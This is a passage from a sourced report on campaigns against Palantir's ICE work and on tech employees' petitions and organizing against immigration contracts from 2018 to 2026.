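Mijente picked universities where Palantir recruited heavily. It had in mind the students who tried to keep Dow Chemical, the maker of napalm, from recruiting on campus during the Vietnam War. On November 19, students protested at 16 universities in the United States and Britain, as Kesslen and Ingram reported in *Campus activists find a target at the intersection of immigration and technology*. At Duke that September, a student, Cat Jeon, had stood beside the Palantir recruiter's table and asked people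 in line whether they knew about ICE, and some of them left. Duke and Carnegie Mellon both declined to bar the company, saying students could choose their own employers.

Lesbians Who Tech dropped Palantir as a sponsor in 2019. The Grace Hopper Celebration, the largest conference for women in computing, did the same that year after a petition with 200 signatures. Neither decision is attributed to Mijente, though both followed months of publicity about ICE.

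Nobody has measured whether any of this made it harder for Palantir to hire. One recruiter told Kesslen and Ingram that protests could persuade an employee who was already thinking of leaving to quit. Another said that fewer than 10 percent of candidates asked about an employer's social positions. Students who would never have applied to Palantir gave up nothing by signing the pledge, and the totals do not separate them from those who might have applied.

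### Purge Palantir

The campaign grew again in Donald Trump's second term, under the name Purge Palantir. It brings together groups that oppose Palantir's work for ICE, for the Israeli military and in health care. In the interview *Palantir is really toxic*, two of its organizers told Constanze and Vorkul that it had grown out of No Tech for ICE. On July 14, 2025, protesters gathered at Palantir offices in several cities, including Seattle, Denver and Palo Alto. Police arrested at least four people in New York, Democracy Now! reported. Mijente announced three weeks later that it had joined dozens of other groups in the campaign.

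Accounts differ slightly on who runs the Purge Palantir campaign. *The Purge Palantir Campaign* (Hammond, 2026) names AFSC as the leader of a broad coalition that includes Mijente, National Nurses United and Jewish Voice for Peace. AFSC says only that its organizer is "supporting" the campaign, which has a separate website. It seems safest to call the campaign a coalition in which AFSC does much of the research and coordination.

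Mijente has continued to work against Palantir's campus recruitment. With AFSC and other groups, it co-sponsored the online *From Minneapolis to Gaza Purge Palantir Workshop*, where a Mijente organizer was scheduled to speak about keeping Palantir off campuses. Purge Palantir's *Palantir is building tools for mass surveillance* now offers students a graduation pledge. AFSC also distributes Mijente's toolkit on local surveillance.

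When Palantir moved to the Miami area, Mijente and Purge Palantir held a protest in nearby Aventura on March 3, 2026, which Mijente advertised as *Pa'Fuera Palantir* (2026). According to Reta's *Protests follow Palantir into South Florida*, Cathy Carrillo of Mijente called it the first of several events in an "Unwelcoming Party". In July 2026, Mijente's political director, Tania Unzueta, testified about *The Tech Behind ICE*, a new report she had contributed to. Her statement appears in *Witness Testimony* (Office of Rep. Ramirez, 2026).

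Neither Hammond nor AFSC names TWC as a partner, and TWC is not on the list that Our Revolution, a progressive political group, gave for a set of coordinated protests. These lists cover only a few of the dozens of groups involved, so TWC may have joined without being named. Still, no document links TWC to Mijente in this campaign, whereas the leaflets and the Bay Area coalition linked them in 2019.

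Tech workers have taken part through other organizations. Hossam Nasr of No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against Microsoft's work for Israel, joined the Seattle protest, according to Truthout's *Organizers Are Demanding Palantir Drop Contracts With ICE and Israeli Military*. Former Palantir employees also criticized the company in a 2025 open letter. Nurses are the largest group of workers in the campaign. Hundreds of them protested in eight cities on August 27, 2026, as announced in National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand 'Palantir Out!'*. Their union wants the hospital chain HCA to drop Palantir's scheduling software, which it blames for unworkable shifts. The nurses are therefore pressuring one of Palantir's customers from the inside, whereas Mijente and TWC had hoped Palantir's own workers would pressure Palantir.

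The campaign's best-documented success is also in health care. New York City's public hospitals decided not to renew their contract with Palantir when it ran out in October 2026. The Intercept's *Palantir Will No Longer Profit Off of New Yorkers' Health Data* (2026) attributed the decision to the outlet's own exposure of the deal. AFSC's *Facing public outrage, NYC Hospital CEO announces Palantir contract will not be renewed* credited the organization's published map of Palantir's clients and investors with first uncovering the contract.

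Purge Palantir also publishes a list of members of Congress who have taken money from the company. Its organizers said in August 2026 that 12 or 14 members up for reelection had promised to take no more. Others have given away past donations or pledged to. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi gave $29,300 to immigrant rights groups, and Representative Pat Ryan pledged to pass on more than $93,000 from Palantir's leaders. Not all of the "activism wins" on AFSC's longer list can be credited to Purge Palantir, because the list goes back to 2019 and includes decisions made years before the campaign existed, such as the sale of George Soros's stake in Palantir.

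### Palantir's work for ICE in 2026

None of these gains affected the ICE contracts, and the organizers do not expect to end them soon. They told Constanze and Vorkul that under Trump "there's not a lot of room to affect" what Palantir earns from the US government. They see more leverage over private companies and foreign governments, perhaps especially in Europe.

ICE has meanwhile found new uses for Palantir. In January 2026, *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) covered allegations that ICE was using a Palantir tool with data from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, to find people to arrest. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported that by August ICE was planning to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars for data to feed into a Palantir system. Under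 that plan, the data brokers and Palantir, which Mijente had traced separately when it investigated arrests in sanctuary cities, would supply a single system.

Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reported that ICE also let recruits who had not yet passed background checks see restricted information in ELITE, Palantir's app for locating people to arrest. The government had never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE, Loftus wrote. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, reported that in October ICE canceled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for a system that tracks visa screening and moved the work to Palantir without naming a price.

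Karp's public position has changed more than Palantir's contracts have. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025) reported that he was defending Trump's immigration policies in December 2025. In November 2026 he said the crackdown had gone too far, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). But he was agreeing with Trump, who had just admitted overreach, so the remark is poor evidence that eight years of protest had changed Karp's mind.

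## Petitions by company employees and the support they received

### Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon in 2018

Employees at much larger companies petitioned their managers over immigration contracts in the same year that Palantir's staff did. Microsoft employees began protesting against the company's $19.4 million contract with ICE in June 2018, according to Bhuiyan (2019) in *GitHub employees demand company cancel ICE contracts in open letter*. More than 300 signed a letter to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. He replied in an internal memo that Microsoft's work for ICE supported email, calendars, messaging and document management, and had nothing to do with separating families at the border.

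The employees contacted Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists and technical workers, which picketed Microsoft's flagship store in New York on June 25. *On the march against tech company complicity* (Ramirez, 2018) quoted an anonymous statement in which the employees asked Microsoft to end the contract and submit such work to ethical review. They also named as partners Color of Change, a racial justice organization, and NWDC Resistance, which opposes an immigration detention center in Washington State, but did not name Mijente or TWC.

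On July 31, the day protesters taped a letter to Palantir's door in Palo Alto, Science for the People and Movimiento Cosecha held a protest of almost 100 people in Manhattan. It moved from Microsoft's office to Salesforce's and then to an Amazon bookstore. Organizers read the employees' letters aloud, and some Microsoft staff on their way home stopped to say they approved. Police arrested six activists who sat down in front of the bookstore. Ramirez, writing for a socialist newspaper that sympathized with the protest, saw it as what Marisa Franco of Mijente had called a "tech-immigrant alliance", although the immigrant group that co-organized it was Cosecha rather than Mijente.

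TWC's help is easiest to document at Salesforce, where more than 650 people signed an open letter about the company's work for CBP. They asked managers to rethink this work now that the government had adopted "zero tolerance", the policy behind the family separations. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, replied that he opposed the policy and had given money to legal groups at the border, but that Salesforce's products were not directly involved in the separations. He kept the contract, and RAICES, a Texas legal aid group, turned down a $250,000 donation from the company because of it.

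TWC volunteers helped organize a rally for the Salesforce employees, according to KQED's *The Latest Tech 'Disruption'*. That July they held the first of a planned series of forums in San Francisco, where more than 100 tech workers spent two hours criticizing their employers. Some complained that nondisclosure agreements discouraged them from talking to people at other companies. TWC also ran sessions on labor history for people who had never belonged to a union. It hoped workers would feel safer speaking out if they saw others do it, but one TWC volunteer would not give KQED their name for fear of losing their job.

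In a letter to Jeff Bezos, Amazon employees objected to the sale of facial recognition software to ICE and the police. They also asked Amazon to remove Palantir from its cloud servers, a demand that employees at Microsoft and Salesforce had not made. It isn't clear how they knew that Palantir was a customer. They cannot have learned it from *Who's Behind ICE?*, because the researchers finished that report more than two weeks after Ramirez had described the letter. Immigrant activists may have told them earlier, but the timing doesn't show whether they did. Employees of Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, later protested against the Palantir connection too, which suggests that Amazon had not ended it.

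### Google and GitHub in 2019

In August 2019 a group of employees called Googlers for Human Rights petitioned Google not to bid for a cloud computing contract with CBP. They also wanted it to refuse any work for ICE or the Office of Refugee Resettlement, a federal agency that provides services for refugees, until the agencies stopped "engaging in human rights abuses". The petition had 70 signatures on a Wednesday, according to Fortune (2019), and more than 800 by Friday morning, according to KQED's *Google Employees Call for Pledge Not to Work With ICE*. Bids had been due on August 1, two weeks earlier, and Google did not tell KQED whether it had shown interest.

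The dispute at GitHub that October concerned a much smaller contract, worth roughly $200,000. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, defended its renewal in an email to staff. He explained that ICE had a license to run GitHub's software on its own machines and that GitHub did not know which projects ICE used it for. Friedman also promised $500,000 to nonprofits helping immigrants. *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub’s ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019) reported that staff at GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, circulated a supporting letter that called everyone at Microsoft complicit. The employees who wrote it stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

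GitHub's employees argued in a letter that the company had held a "seat at the table" for more than two years "with little to show for it". Jacinta González of Mijente made the same argument in the Los Angeles Times, saying that no chief executive who had met Trump after the 2016 election had changed his policies. She also said that Mijente was "proud of the workers at these companies". Her comments gave the employees public support from an organization that represented people facing deportation, but they do not show that Mijente helped write the letter or advised the employees who wrote it.

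Google fired three employees over their informal protests against its contracts with CBP. The acting head of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, said that the company had "arguably violated" the law. OnLabor's *Tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power* cites the case as an example of the retaliation that office workers face when they organize without a union.

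### Advice and money from Coworker.org

Tech workers who feared this sort of retaliation could turn to Coworker.org, whose staff advise employees on workplace campaigns, whether or not they have a union. Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Tech workers are organizing. Meet the labor vets whispering in their ears* (2020) describes a call between one of its campaign specialists and Dare Brewer, a Tesla salesperson in Virginia. Tesla had cut sales commissions, and Brewer had started a petition on Coworker.org for a 15 percent rise in base pay.

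The separate Coworker Solidarity Fund pays stipends of $2,500. Current and former tech employees and contractors in any job can apply, but each can receive only one stipend. The money can cover legal fees and other expenses, such as a phone that the employer doesn't own. According to the fund's donation page on ActBlue, many of these organizers face retaliation, including losing their jobs. The stipend would not go far for someone on an engineer's salary, though it would help a warehouse worker or a contractor more.

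The fund asks applicants to show that they are trying to improve working conditions. A petition against an ICE contract does not obviously qualify, but the donation page also mentions efforts to improve companies' "products", so the fund might well accept one. It has supported more than 300 workers across all industries. Its tech fund is closed to applications and reopens only when donations cover at least five stipends.

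Neither the fund's account of its history nor its rules mention any work with Mijente. Even Coworker.org's tie to TWC is weak. In January 2019, Coworker.org and TWC's New York chapter co-sponsored a panel on the previous year's protests. About 250 people attended the panel, held at a publisher's office in New York. Tech Action's *The New Tech Worker Movement* lists Science for the People as another co-sponsor. The speakers included a food service worker from Facebook and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, who also spoke at Take Back Tech that summer.

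### The retreat under Biden

The first wave of petitions did not last. The Tech Workers Coalition wrote in 2025 that tech workers' protests "fell back" under Joe Biden even though deportations continued. Levi gave the same explanation in 2026 and added that the campaigns of Trump's first term "had no effect on corporate policy". The answers from Nadella, Benioff and Friedman support this claim for Microsoft, Salesforce and GitHub, at least while the petitions were running.

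Levi blamed the failure partly on the employees' approach. Many had believed that technology companies shared their liberal values and would respond to a polite request. Executives could also tell staff that dropping ICE would cost the company all its business with the US government. Levi was unsure whether this claim was true but thought it had discouraged many people from continuing. Levi therefore suggested asking companies to stop selling cloud services to Palantir and other ICE contractors, which are private customers. The suggestion is sensible, though Amazon's employees made the same request in 2018, apparently without success.

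Press coverage supports the idea of a decline. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched almost 12,000 articles in US newspapers and found 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft since the late 1980s. These included leaks, lawsuits and resignations as well as petitions. The number peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. But Abdalla acknowledges that newspapers may have lost interest, and two companies do not represent the whole industry. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) also reported fewer collective actions in 2021. The two researchers who kept that count said the nature of the actions had changed.

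Some of the protest moved from immigration to Project Nimbus, a $1.22 billion cloud contract with Israel. In October 2021, more than 500 Amazon and Google employees called on the companies to cancel it. Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers* (2021) announced that over 40 organizations had launched No Tech for Apartheid to support them. Mijente's campaign inspired the name, according to *No Tech for Apartheid*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups. The Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) also supported the campaign. The retreat TWC described was therefore sharper for protest over immigration than for tech workers' protest in general.

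### New petitions in 2025 and 2026

The first public dissent of Trump's second term came from former Palantir employees. In May 2025, weeks after ICE ordered its new deportation tool from the company, thirteen of them, including engineers, managers and a member of the privacy and civil liberties team, published a letter through NPR (2025). They accused Palantir of abandoning its code of conduct and hoped to start a "domino effect" in Silicon Valley. The group was small compared with Palantir's workforce of about 4,000, but public criticism could be costly because most people who leave the company are asked to sign non-disparagement agreements and many own its stock. Palantir did not respond to NPR.

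NPR does not connect the letter to Mijente or TWC. In a statement the following month, TWC cited former Palantir employees as opponents of the crackdown but did not claim to have worked with them. It urged tech workers to find out who makes decisions at their companies and to win over colleagues one by one. TWC said it was still looking for ways to hold events and mobilize people against ICE, so it probably was not yet running a large campaign of its own.

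The next petition, ICEout.tech, began after ICE agents shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis on January 7, 2026. It grew quickly after Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in the same city on January 24, LeadDev (2026) reported. Both were US citizens. The signers asked their chief executives to call the White House and demand that ICE leave American cities, to cancel all contracts with ICE, and to condemn its violence publicly. They had some reason to think a call could work, since tech leaders had reportedly talked Trump out of sending the National Guard to San Francisco the previous October.

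Anne Diemer, a human resources consultant, organized the ICEout.tech letter. More than 450 people had signed it by late January, but only about 270 gave their names, according to TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs* (2026). Diemer said the others feared being laid off and losing their health insurance. By February 6, the letter had over 1,700 signatures. Levi promoted it on TWC's website and noted that many executives had signed, but neither TWC nor Mijente appears as an organizer.

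Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about protecting democratic rights at home. HR Grapevine (2026) reported that, as of January 28, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple had posted nothing about the killing. Dean's and Amodei's statements partly met the third demand but did not address the contracts.

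Google employees started a separate petition about the company's work for ICE and CBP. Bloomberg Law's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026) reported more than 900 signatures on February 6, and Blood in the Machine's *Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace* later reported more than 1,200. Workers affiliated with No Tech for Apartheid organized the petition, according to GoodElectronics. Mijente's influence was indirect. No Tech for Apartheid, a movement about Israel, had taken its name from Mijente's campaign, and members of that movement then organized against ICE.

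The signers wanted Google to end the contracts, disclose its government work and protect vulnerable staff, including contractors in cafeterias and data centers. They also asked for an emergency staff meeting where managers would answer unfiltered questions live. Google declined to comment to Bloomberg. HRD's *More than 1,000 Google workers raise alarm over company’s links to ICE* reported that Google had earlier described some of its work for DHS as basic cloud infrastructure available to many customers. Nadella had defended Microsoft's contract similarly eight years earlier. Employees also told Blood in the Machine that Google was removing posts about ICE from an internal forum and warning the people who wrote them.

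More than 1,000 Salesforce employees also asked their chief executive to drop the company's ICE contracts, according to Levi. The 2018 letter about CBP drew about 650 signatures, even though employees had less reason to fear for their jobs then.

### Retaliation and lasting organization

Levi believes the first wave of petitions helped later union drives, even though it changed no contracts. Some research supports this. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicted involvement in labor organizing. Many of the 44 US organizers interviewed for the paper, who came from 28 workplaces, saw ethical concerns and labor demands as inseparable. One data worker, for example, was horrified to realize that data they had labeled might have helped train weapons.

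The interviews show how protest can turn into organization, but not how often it does. Sum and colleagues spoke only to people who had organized, and recruited some of them through TWC's Slack channel, so they probably missed anyone who signed a letter in 2018 and then gave up. Most of the interviewees were full-time employees at technology companies, and three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns.

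In these accounts, retaliation seems to help organizers when it angers workers who expect to stay, and to defeat them when it drives those workers out. At two workplaces, managers fired employees who had spoken out, and their colleagues started a union in response. One organizer said they had wanted "a more durable organization" to protect people who criticized the company. But layoffs frightened others into silence, and workers on H-1B visas had to be especially careful because losing their jobs could force them to leave the country. One union dissolved after its company laid off some staff and then offered to pay the rest to leave, which most of them accepted.

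Employers can also penalize organizers without firing them. Some organizers interviewed for *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022) described poor performance reviews after they joined a collective action, or a manager who turned against them. Others feared losing their coworkers' respect. These penalties are harder to prove than a dismissal and would be hard to count. Abdalla argues that companies have also learned to resist worker pressure by writing contracts that they cannot cancel over employee objections.

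Google employees now have a union, the Alphabet Workers Union, but it represents only a minority of them and so cannot negotiate a collective agreement. KQED (2026) reported that in July 2026 the union's members delivered a petition for protection against layoffs with 4,500 signatures. That was more than three times as many as the ICE petition was known to have that winter. The union's organization may explain part of the difference, but employees may also sign more readily when their own jobs are at stake.

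Other unions have taken up immigration as a workplace issue. The Amazon Labor Union has published demands for Amazon and promised to respond when immigration enforcement affects its members. United Videogame Workers-CWA's *We Don't Play With ICE* (2026) advertises a December 7 training session for game workers, many of whom are immigrants or hold visas. Attendees will learn how to confront managers as a group and demand that the company refuse to cooperate with immigration agents who lack a warrant signed by a judge. An employer could meet this demand and still keep its government contracts.
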